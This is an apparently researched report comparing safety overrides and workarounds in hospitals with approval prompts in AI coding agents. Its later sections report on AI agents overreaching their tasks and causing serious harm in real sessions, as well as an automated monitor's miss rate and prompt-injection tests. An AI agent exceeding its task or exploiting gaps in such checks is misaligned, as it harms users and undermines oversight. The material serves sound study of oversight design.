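Four delays among 194 alerts is about 2%, and it is hard to say whether the benefit of the block justified them. More clinicians avoided a dangerous combination, but many patients who take both drugs would never have bled, so not every changed order prevented a bleed. A patient who goes without an antibiotic for a serious infection can also deteriorate quickly. The board's decision was reasonable given what it knew, but it does not prove that the block did more harm than good.

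The difference between the trials' results suggests that blocking an order changes clinicians' behaviour much more than requiring a reason does. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody randomised clinicians between the two designs and the trials also used different drug pairs and control groups.

### Hard stops in 32 studies

The 2018 review by Powers and colleagues covers 32 studies of hard stops for drugs, tests and documentation. According to TechTarget, 11 of the 15 studies that measured how hospitals delivered care found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. After introducing hard stops, some hospitals had fewer blood clots among trauma patients or fewer allergic reactions to drugs, and others ordered fewer unnecessary MRI scans for back pain.

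Four studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three. The fourth tested reminders for doctors to renew orders for physically restraining a patient. Both types did better than no alert, and there was no difference between them. No study compared how often the two types led to harm, although the near-hard stop trial made that comparison seem the most urgent.

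Only ten of the 32 studies reported how users reacted to the hard stops, and three of those found poor acceptance. In one, a hospital made doctors record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could complete a note template. Documentation did not increase, and users said they avoided the template because of the hard stops. In another, the researchers suspected that staff entered false values to stay below the threshold for a hard stop. In the third, many clinicians clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory records.

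A false entry can be worse than an override, because a colleague who sees an invented pain score has no reason to doubt it. In studies where users accepted hard stops, the people running the projects tended to credit staff involvement in the design and quick responses to complaints, and one team credited the rarity of the stops. These explanations are weaker evidence than the comparisons because the teams were judging their own projects.

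### Later trials and patients' health

Research since then confirms that alerts can change prescribing, but how much patients benefit remains unclear. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies. Prescribing improved in 8 of 12 randomised trials of interruptive alerts, and in 38 of 43 studies that compared periods before and after an alert or followed trends over time. The non-randomised designs are weaker and may overstate the alerts' effect, for example by crediting them with improvements that were already under way. The review counts the near-hard stop trial as a success for prescribing, which shows how little we can learn about safety from such a count. Interaction warnings were among the less successful types, with improvement in 5 of 10 studies.

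In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) held studies of interaction warnings to a stricter standard, accepting only randomised trials and prospective cohort studies with a control group. They found eight, with 43,413 patients in total. The warnings roughly doubled the odds of the intended change in prescribing, although the confidence interval almost included no effect. The warnings did not significantly reduce the harm they targeted. The odds ratio for harmful interactions was 0.86, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.34, so the data are compatible with anything from a 44% reduction in the odds to a 34% increase.

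This uncertainty matters when judging a hospital that removes an alert. If the alert was preventing injuries, removing it puts patients at risk. If it changed a few prescriptions but prevented no injuries, the hospital saves its doctors' time and loses little. AHRQ's reviewers could not estimate the net benefit of alerts in general, because the figures for errors prevented and for overrides and fatigue come from different studies in different settings.

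A recent hard stop on unnecessary tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often spreads in hospitals, had better results than the near-hard stop on warfarin. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* reports fewer unnecessary tests, lower infection rates and no reported harm from delayed testing. Some of the fall in infections may reflect fewer tests rather than less illness, because the test cannot distinguish patients who are ill from those who merely carry the bacterium. Still, avoiding the treatment of healthy carriers is a benefit.

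### Do stronger stops backfire?

The best available evidence, from Strom's trials, goes against the idea that stronger stops lead doctors to dismiss more warnings, at least for the one drug pair tested over six months. Clinicians reordered the drug after 75% of the alerts that required a response and 72% of the passive ones, a difference well within chance. With the near-hard stop, the reordering rate was 43%, compared with 87% in the control group.

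The evidence on workarounds is much weaker. No trial seems to have randomised the strength of a stop and also counted workarounds. The three discouraging studies in the Powers review show that hard stops can lead people to avoid a template or enter poor data, but only ten studies reported users' reactions, too few to show how common this is. Even the near-hard stop trial could have missed some workarounds, as the barcode scanning logs did. A prescriber in a hurry could have claimed that the antibiotic was to prevent pneumonia, or asked a colleague in the control group to place the order.

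Few prescribers seem to object formally to accurate warnings. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a 2022–2023 pilot trial of alerts that warned prescribers about errors in initial prescriptions for newer blood thinners. Incomplete data caused false alerts in 16 of 243 cases (6.6%), and only one prescriber asked to leave the trial. The researchers took this as a sign that the alerts were acceptable. Prescribers may also have stayed because dismissing an unwelcome alert takes less effort than asking to be excluded.

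One hospital withdrew the near-hard stop because it was so strict that it delayed treatment, not because doctors complained about the inconvenience. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, which did not block anything, because nurses were getting too many. Two cases are too few to tell whether hospitals remove hard stops more often than soft ones, particularly as most removals probably go unpublished.

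Hard stops may be harder to keep in use because each false alarm blocks a safe order. In the earlier example, doctors using soft stops would have to dismiss 99 false alarms. With hard stops, the same software would block 99 safe orders to prevent 9 dangerous ones, and each patient whose order was blocked would wait until someone reached a pharmacist.

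## Workarounds and unapproved tools

A nurse whose scanner won't read a barcode faces much the same choice as a doctor at a hard stop. The patient needs the drug, and the nurse can wait for a fix or find another way to give it. Researchers have followed nurses on drug rounds and compared what they did with the hospital's rules, so studies of barcode scanning give a fuller picture of workarounds than prescribing records do.

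### How a workaround takes hold

A workaround often begins as a sensible response to an awkward situation. Koppel and colleagues found computer carts that had to stay in the corridor because they were too big for patients' rooms or needed to be plugged in. Nurses scanned the drug at the cart, then took the scanner into the room to scan the patient's wristband. If the drug was meant for someone else, the alarm appeared on the cart, where the nurse couldn't see it. But the drug was nearly always the right one and arrived on time, so the nurse had no reason to work differently.

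New staff may learn a workaround as the normal method. This is an inference, because Koppel and colleagues recorded workarounds already in use and did not watch them spread. But staff often reported the workarounds, and hospital committees routinely discussed them. The researchers suspected that some had become accepted as "best practices", in which case the study would have missed them.

A rough calculation shows why nurses who skip scans seldom see anything go wrong. In one year at four of the hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient instead of overriding the alert, or nearly four for every 1,000 scans. If skipped scans are as risky as the others, a nurse who skips 100 has about a two in three chance (0.996¹⁰⁰) of missing no useful alerts.

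Most errors also do little visible harm. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, the plan for a 2025 study, cites an estimate of 37 million administration errors a year in English hospitals, of which 7.5% are moderate or severe. Combining this with the American alert data gives about three moderate or severe errors for every 10,000 skipped scans. At that rate, a nurse who skips 1,000 scans has a 74% chance of causing no such error, while a hospital whose nurses skip 100,000 should expect about 30. The calculation mixes American alerts with English errors, and nurses would have noticed some of the errors without scanning, but one nurse's experience is still a poor guide to the risk across a hospital.

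*Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a 2013 review, mentions a study in which nurses avoided having to report errors by redefining what counted as an error.

Managers may not be able to tell from the log that anything is wrong. Suppose a dose is two tablets in separate packets, and the nurse scans one packet twice. The log shows two correct tablets, even if the unscanned packet holds a tablet that looks the same but has a different strength. Some hospitals require a second nurse to confirm high-risk drugs, but Koppel and colleagues found that the second nurse sometimes confirmed without looking. A manager who presses staff for a higher scanning rate could therefore get more scans like these without any more checking.

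### Why nurses skip the scan

Of the 15 types of workaround in the study by Koppel and colleagues, seven left out a step, seven added or changed one, and one put the steps in the wrong order. The researchers traced them to 31 causes:

| Kind of cause | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 12 | A sticker reminding nurses to scan the barcode covers the barcode |
| Technology | 11 | The scanner beeps for both good and bad scans, so nurses ignore it |
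| Task | 3 | A patient's own medicine from home has no barcode |
| Environment | 3 | Insulin is in a refrigerator far from the scanner |
| Patient | 2 | The patient is asleep or too agitated to scan |

Organisational and technological causes contributed to all 15 types of workaround. Some problems were also self-reinforcing. After a few batteries had failed, staff kept the devices charging all the time, which wore the batteries out faster. One hospital system eventually replaced the batteries in every machine.

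Nurses mostly gave faulty equipment as their reason for overrides. They overrode the patient check on 4.2% of the 142,203 occasions when they gave someone one or more drugs, less often than they overrode the medication check. The study's summary incorrectly describes this figure as a share of patients, but the same patient can be counted many times. The reason was a missing or unreadable wristband in 60% of the patient-check overrides, and a dead battery, broken scanner or other equipment failure in another 22%.

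Nurses blamed slow or difficult scanning for only 12 of the 6,035 patient overrides. That is probably an undercount, since they knew the system was recording their answers and a missing wristband sounds like a better reason than slow scanning. Koppel and colleagues warn that the override data do not show how common each workaround was.

These observations date from 2003 to 2006, and hospitals have since had time to buy better scanners. But workarounds were still common in Dutch data from 2014 to 2016.

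### Do workarounds cause errors?

Dutch researchers sent trained pharmacy students to accompany 272 nurses in four hospitals. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) reports at least one workaround in 66% of 5,793 drug administrations to 1,230 patients. A later paper on the same data, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, reports 62.7%. Common workarounds included not scanning at all and giving a drug to a patient who had no wristband to scan.

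This rate is several times the American override rate, but the two are not comparable because the Dutch observers also counted workarounds that do not appear in logs.

Errors were more common when nurses used a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). If nurses made errors in 10% of administrations without a workaround, this odds ratio would imply errors in about 25% of those with one, which is about 2.5 times the rate, not three times.

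The finding is correlational, and workload is the most obvious alternative explanation. A nurse with too many patients may skip scans and also make mistakes that the skipped scans did not cause. The later Dutch paper linked workload to workarounds, which occurred in 85% of administrations when each nurse had six or more patients, compared with 45% when each had five or fewer (adjusted odds ratio 5.61). Some of that gap may reflect differences between hospitals, because average staffing ranged from four to seven patients per nurse and each hospital used different software.

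To see whether workload could explain the whole link between workarounds and errors, suppose workarounds do no harm, and nurses make errors in 30% of medication administrations on busy shifts and 10% on quiet ones. Suppose also that there are 1,000 administrations on each kind of shift, and that nurses use workarounds in 85% of those on busy shifts and 45% of those on quiet ones.

- With a workaround, there are 300 errors in 1,300 administrations (23%).
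- Without a workaround, there are 100 errors in 700 administrations (14%).

The odds ratio is 1.8, even though no workaround caused an error. Raising the error rate to 40% on busy shifts and lowering it to 5% on quiet ones increases the odds ratio to 2.7, still below the Dutch figure. Staffing alone would have to affect errors enormously to explain the whole result, but it could explain part of it, and other shared causes could explain more. For example, if the pharmacy sends the wrong strength of tablet, the nurse may not be able to scan it or give the right dose.

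Omitted doses made up 78% of the errors, drugs nobody had ordered 8%, and wrong doses 6%. Scanning is best at catching a wrong drug, dose or patient, and it is less clear how skipping a scan would make a nurse miss a dose. Koppel and colleagues describe one workaround that could do so, in which the nurse records a drug as given before the patient has swallowed it. But an overworked nurse is also likely to miss doses. A stronger study would compare administrations by the same nurse on the same round, when workload is nearly constant.

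### A partly used check can still protect patients

Barcode scanning can still help when workarounds are frequent. The UK study plan describes four systematic reviews suggesting that scanning may reduce errors involving the wrong patient, drug, dose or route, though it has little effect on drugs given at the wrong time. Results varied considerably between studies, perhaps because hospitals introduced and used the systems differently. *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* cites reductions in administration errors of up to 54%, but that is the best result, not a typical one.

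These reviews mostly compare hospitals with and without scanning, whereas the Dutch study compares medication administrations within hospitals that all have it. Suppose proper scanning would prevent 80 of every 100 errors, but workarounds disable the check half the time. Scanning would still prevent 40 of them.

That benefit would shrink if nurses stopped checking for themselves because they trusted the scanner. Koppel and colleagues saw signs of this in some nurses, who relied on the alarm to catch a wrong drug and did not read the label first. If such a nurse also scans a spare wristband, neither the nurse nor the scanner has confirmed that the drug is meant for the patient receiving it.

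Staff have less reason to avoid a check that saves them work. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, a study of pharmacists at a children's hospital, participants said scanning saved time when it replaced a manual double-check by a colleague. But one study found that scanning made nurses' drug rounds longer, and another found no change in the time nurses spent giving drugs.

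### When the exception becomes the routine

Some safeguards include an official way to bypass them. Patients' records are confidential, but a doctor may urgently need the record of a patient from another ward. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, argues that care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules, so clinicians must be able to bypass them in emergencies.

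Norwegian hospitals have three levels of access. Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a 2014 audit of four hospital trusts by Norway's auditor general, describes them:

- With normal access, employees can automatically open the records of patients their unit is treating.
- With self-authorised access, they can open the record of someone who is on another ward, has gone home or has not yet arrived, if they enter a reason.
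- With emergency access, they can open records across physical medicine, psychiatry and addiction care, again after entering a reason.

Staff in Norwegian hospitals routinely authorised their own access to patient records but rarely used emergency access. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014) describes a study of eight hospitals in central Norway where staff authorised themselves 54,096 times in one month, or 17% of all record openings, and used emergency access 67 times. In Hystad's own data from a trust in southern Norway, 180 of the 33,577 exceptions over two months were emergencies.

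Much of this was ordinary office work. The most common reason at the southern trust was internal control or quality assurance, with 10,031 openings. Another 4,375 were for documents that insurers, lawyers or public bodies had requested. Over the two months, secretaries used exceptions an average of about 20 times each, and senior doctors about eight.

Such heavy use weakened the safeguard. The recorded reasons were meant to let someone check afterwards whether an employee had been snooping. But *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) found that one hospital's log was too large, and its reasons too uninformative, to audit feasibly for misuse. Eight years later, Riksrevisjonen found that the systems at all four trusts accepted any word, or even a single character, as a reason. None of the trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative,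 and the auditors concluded that it would be almost a matter of chance whether a trust caught anyone snooping.

Self-authorising is an override, but typing only a full stop as the reason is closer to a workaround because it skips the required explanation. The two look the same in a simple count of exceptions.

Problems with the system, not just carelessness, shaped how staff used it. Hystad asked a panel of users to rank the main problems. The top two were that the automatic rules did not cover enough of their normal work and that the list of reasons often lacked the real one. Some users also said that authorising themselves made them feel mistrusted, as if they were doing something illegal.

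Moving the most common cases into normal access would leave fewer exceptions to check, but each case moved would let more people open records without explaining why. Riksrevisjonen criticised the trusts because employees could already see more than they needed.

Better analysis of the logs might avoid this trade-off. Hystad describes a pilot at Oslo University Hospital in which software searched 7.3 million record openings for unusual patterns. It gave 150 of them especially high scores, and the hospital passed 29 on to managers. That is a manageable number, but we can't tell from it how much snooping the software missed.

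Monitoring can also deter people who have a good reason to open a record. In one Norwegian study that Hystad cites, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once skipped information they should have read, because the system would record their access. Override counts don't include these cases because the employee never opens the record.

### The compliance budget

Hospital staff and office workers both have to comply with many safeguards at once. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their reasons largely concerned how burdensome compliance was and what they gained from it. The researchers concluded that people comply up to a threshold, after which compliance falls. Employers can change that threshold and choose which rules to prioritize within it.

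Suppose an employee will put up with ten minutes of security work a day. Logging in takes four minutes and encrypting files takes five. The company then adds a three-minute form for sharing documents, which brings the total to twelve. The employee has to drop something, and if encryption is the most tedious task, they may stop encrypting files, even if encryption prevented far more harm than the form would. The company would miss this effect if it assessed the form on its own.

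The idea is plausible, but 17 interviews can't show that a shared budget exists. Employees might instead judge each rule separately and skip those that take more effort than they seem to be worth. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of 126 employees' reasons for not complying, found that the employees saw security as conflicting with productive work, which fits either explanation. An employer could test which is right by adding a burdensome rule for a random half of its staff and checking whether they became less careful about an unrelated one.

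The Dutch barcode data give each account some support. Nurses with more patients used more workarounds, as one would expect if their tolerance ran out sooner. But nurses did not use more workarounds for patients who needed more drugs, although more drugs mean more scanning. Nurses used workarounds in 61% of administrations for patients who needed three or more drugs and 78% for those who needed one, and the researchers found no clear difference after adjusting for staffing and other factors. The extra scanning for one patient may be too small a part of a nurse's day to matter.

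If the budget is real, it could also help explain why some people switch off approval prompts in AI agents and why employees use unapproved AI tools.

### Unapproved AI use

Unapproved AI use is even harder to measure than barcode workarounds. An employer's logs record who opens the approved assistant, but not who uses a chatbot on a private phone. Surveys can cover that use, but they rely on people admitting they broke a rule, and some respondents won't know which tools their employer has approved.

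One likely cause of unapproved AI use is that many employees have no approved tools. Leaders in Deloitte's 2025 survey estimated that around 60% of workers had access to approved AI tools. Any AI that the other 40% or so used at work was presumably unapproved. The estimate doesn't show how many of them used AI, but a ban on unapproved tools at these companies would leave them with no AI to use at work.

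Employees may also turn to unapproved tools because the approved ones are weak. The manufacturer's IT manager explained a reluctance to buy a paid AI product by telling S&P Global that it seemed no better than free ChatGPT, and employees can make the same comparison. If the approved assistant also can't read the files they need, a personal account may be the quickest way to finish the work. Staff at the Norwegian hospitals had a similar problem with record access. They went outside the normal route mainly when it did not cover their ordinary duties.

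Office workers are under less pressure to break the rule than nurses are, because they can usually write the report without AI, while a nurse has to give the drug. But a personal chatbot is much easier to get than a spare patient wristband, and it can help with almost any task. Some people will probably keep using one whatever their employer provides, because they already know it or don't want a manager to see their questions.

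Bans seem to influence some people. Of the 136 British GPs who had stopped using an AI scribe, 12 gave an official request as a reason. The survey doesn't show how well such requests work, because it would count a GP who ignored one as a current user.

Measuring personal AI use before and after an employer introduces an approved tool would be the best way to separate these causes. If people used personal accounts because they had no alternative, most of that use should disappear. If the approved tool is too weak, personal use should continue mainly for the tasks that tool handles badly. If the reason is habit or privacy, personal use should hardly change.

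A before-and-after comparison could still mislead, because AI use is growing anyway. Suppose 20% of employees use personal AI accounts for work, and a company gives half its departments an approved assistant. A year later, the share is 25% in those departments and 35% in the rest. Judged only by the increase from 20% to 25%, the assistant would appear to have failed to reduce unapproved use. Compared with the other departments, it cut such use by ten percentage points. Introducing the assistant to departments in random order would make this comparison fair.

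A drop in unapproved use can also be misleading. If a company approves the chatbot its staff already use, unapproved use falls even though nobody has changed their behaviour. The company's data may still be safer if the approved version has better privacy terms. If the company instead blocks chatbots on the office network and employees switch to their phones, the network log will show no chatbot use while the same information leaves by a route the company can't see.

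## Approval prompts in AI agents

A programmer whose AI agent keeps asking for permission can usually turn off the prompts in the agent's settings. This is easier than working around a broken scanner, as a nurse might, or finding an unapproved tool. Most of the data on how many people turn off the prompts come from Anthropic, an American AI company, which published them in August 2026 to explain why its coding agent would soon stop asking for permission by default.

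### What a prompt asks

Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, can edit files, run commands and use the internet from a programmer's computer. In manual mode it pauses before most such actions. An example prompt in Anthropic's documentation contains a description of the action ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes or no, choose "don't ask again" for commands of that kind, or switch to auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous.

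Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes other ways to reduce the number of prompts. Users can let the agent edit files in their project folder without asking, or write "allow rules" that approve certain commands in advance. They can also bypass permissions, which removes nearly every prompt without adding another check, much like the "YOLO mode" of other agents.

Approval prompts can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained of having to click something every ten seconds. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares five commercial agents with 21 designs from the research literature, found that the only alternative to answering prompts is often an automated reviewer that users have little or no control over.

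### How users respond

Anthropic's usage figures, all vendor-reported, have several different denominators:

| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved an individual permission prompt | 97% of prompts |
| Rejected a plan that the agent presented for approval | 39% of plans |
| Had written a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Had ever bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
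| Started with permissions bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe commands, but infers from the 97% approval rate that many users click through by reflex. The rate alone can't show this. A careful programmer will approve 97% of commands if 97% are harmless, just as a careful doctor will override drug warnings that are mostly wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier rate of 93% for Claude Code. The rise could mean that users have become less careful, or that the agent now proposes fewer bad commands.

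The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users read some of what the agent shows them. But a user who rejects a plan is often asking for a different one, since the "no" option invites them to say what to change. Programmers also seem to object more often to an agent's direction than to the risk of its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan gives users much more to disagree with than a request to run the tests does.

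The 62% combines two very different choices. Clicking "don't ask again" for a routine test command gives up very little protection, while bypassing permissions gives up nearly all of it.

Allow rules are more worrying than they look. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files or send them elsewhere. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are of all users, almost everyone with a rule had effectively switched off the prompts for shell commands. If they are only of those with a rule, about 24% of all active command-line users had done so. Some of them may have wanted only to let the agent run their tests and not realised how much else they were allowing.

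The 25% figure is the clearest sign that prompts often protect nobody, but it is a share of sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Some of those sessions may also have run in an isolated environment, where an agent can do little damage. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in such an environment.

### The planted commands

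Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran.

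The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the full results follow:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), so the testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check. The other 110 would have got past both.

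Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ray and colleagues proposed using a sustained fall of this kind to measure alert fatigue in hospitals. Fatigue within the session can explain only this drop, not the 83% or so of dangerous commands that testers missed early on. They may have arrived with a habit of clicking "yes", or failed to understand the commands. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop either, because fast clickers may have reached 50 prompts more often than careful readers.

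The testers had little reason to care what happened to the files. A programmer who approves deleting a folder at work may lose a week's work, while a tester loses nothing and gets back to the paid task sooner. The detection rate among programmers in their own code could therefore be well above 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times that figure to match the automated check. However, the testers also had a reason to be unusually careful, since they knew they were being evaluated.

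The published results also don't include a false alarm rate, which matters because a check that blocked every command would also have caught every dangerous one. The closest figure comes from Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check works without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

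In a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But Willison points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic had commissioned an outside company to test this, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. Willison would still prefer to run agents without access to anything they could badly damage.

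### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's other main comparison uses real work sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

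These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show which mode had more sessions with serious harm overall. That also depends on how often the safety systems flagged sessions in each mode, which Anthropic's article doesn't report. Suppose programmers ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 3,000 of the automatic ones. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, so auto mode would have had slightly more despite its lower percentage. If the systems had flagged the same number in each mode, auto mode would have had far fewer.

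Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes a Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Anthropic recommends reviewing the agent's actions for such high-stakes changes. Manual sessions may therefore include more of the work that could damage a live database, just as hospital hard stops apply to the riskiest drugs.

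The comparison could also understate the benefit of auto mode. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, so an auto-mode session may contain many more actions that could go wrong. The 6.3% and 2.4% figures are correlational, and it is unclear which way they are biased.

### The change of default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the individual and team plans. Users who had already chosen another mode kept it, though Anthropic asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

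By late November, recent versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. But in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, sessions still start in manual mode unless someone changes the setting. Many programmers who work with patients' data will therefore keep seeing approval prompts.

Anthropic has a safety argument for this change, but also a commercial interest in it, because a product is easier to sell when its users get more work done. It reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review before they become part of a program. These users chose auto mode, so the difference may be partly because more enthusiastic programmers are more likely to choose it.

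### Detection in other experiments

Two experiments from outside Anthropic found that people stopped a much larger share of bad requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests in office tasks such as emailing files. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of messages, travel and shopping. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the day's tasks. Examples included reading private messages and buying a $25 lounge pass.

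| Study | People who saw ordinary prompts | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan | 34 participants who approved every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

People may notice bad requests more when they are common. If so, detection in real work, where dangerous commands are presumably rare, may be closer to Anthropic's figure than to the other two. But the tasks also differed greatly, and volunteers whose only job is to approve or deny requests will probably read them more carefully than a tester trying to finish some code.

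The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues also missed some unsafe requests because the ordinary prompt left out what they needed to know. It might show a file going to an approved recipient, but not that the file contained data the user had said not to send. Another 20 volunteers saw a fuller display with the user's original instruction and the file's history. They approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests, while those who saw the ordinary prompt approved 55%.

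The fuller display added safety friction. The median decision time rose from 16.3 to 33.2 seconds, which would add about 14 minutes over 50 prompts. A standard workload score rose from 27.3 to 43.0, and volunteers approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

Yan tested whether people block more overreach when they see fewer prompts. In one group, an automated reviewer approved eight harmless actions and left participants to decide on the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who saw all 18 requests. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't conflict with the drop that Anthropic found after 50.

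A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach. Overall, the group blocked about 40% of the overreach, the lowest share of the three groups, yet its members felt no less in control than those in the other two.

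### Do experienced users check less?

Experienced users are more likely than new users to let an agent act without asking for approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work well when the agent makes a bad design decision, but an interruption may come too late to stop a command that deletes data in a second.

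Surveys give less support to the idea that experienced users make up for automatic approval in other ways. In the study by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy were more likely to approve the remaining requests without close review, and they used no more safeguards than other developers. Overall, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

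Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing of a security or privacy problem involving agents didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of one, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Some developers might have learned of a problem through their own careless approvals.

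In the survey in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. These answers are self-reported, and the results from the planted commands suggest that people may overstate how careful they are.

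### Reviewing the code instead

Programmers who stop checking an agent's actions can still check the code it produces. Code review can't replace approval entirely, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code. Reviewers also need enough time, and 69% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write.

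The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Their company had told its engineers to double their output with AI. By the end of that period, it produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

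The company coped partly by doing more human review, but mostly by using automated tools, which reviewed about 19% of pull requests at first and about 84% later. Human review grew more slowly than the number of pull requests, so the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Pull requests labelled as AI-written still took about 20% longer to go from first human review to a decision than other pull requests of similar size by the same author.

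This thinner review did not visibly damage the code, as the share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise. But that measure misses faults that nobody has found yet or that developers fixed without undoing the change, and He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The study also covers only one company, which pushed unusually hard for AI use.

Evidence from public software projects is mixed on whether AI-written code takes longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. He et al. found no such increase. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that, on average, projects accepted pull requests faster from every agent it examined than from people. Faster acceptance doesn't necessarily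 rule out a review bottleneck, because developers may give agents simpler tasks, and maintainers can accept code quickly without reading it.

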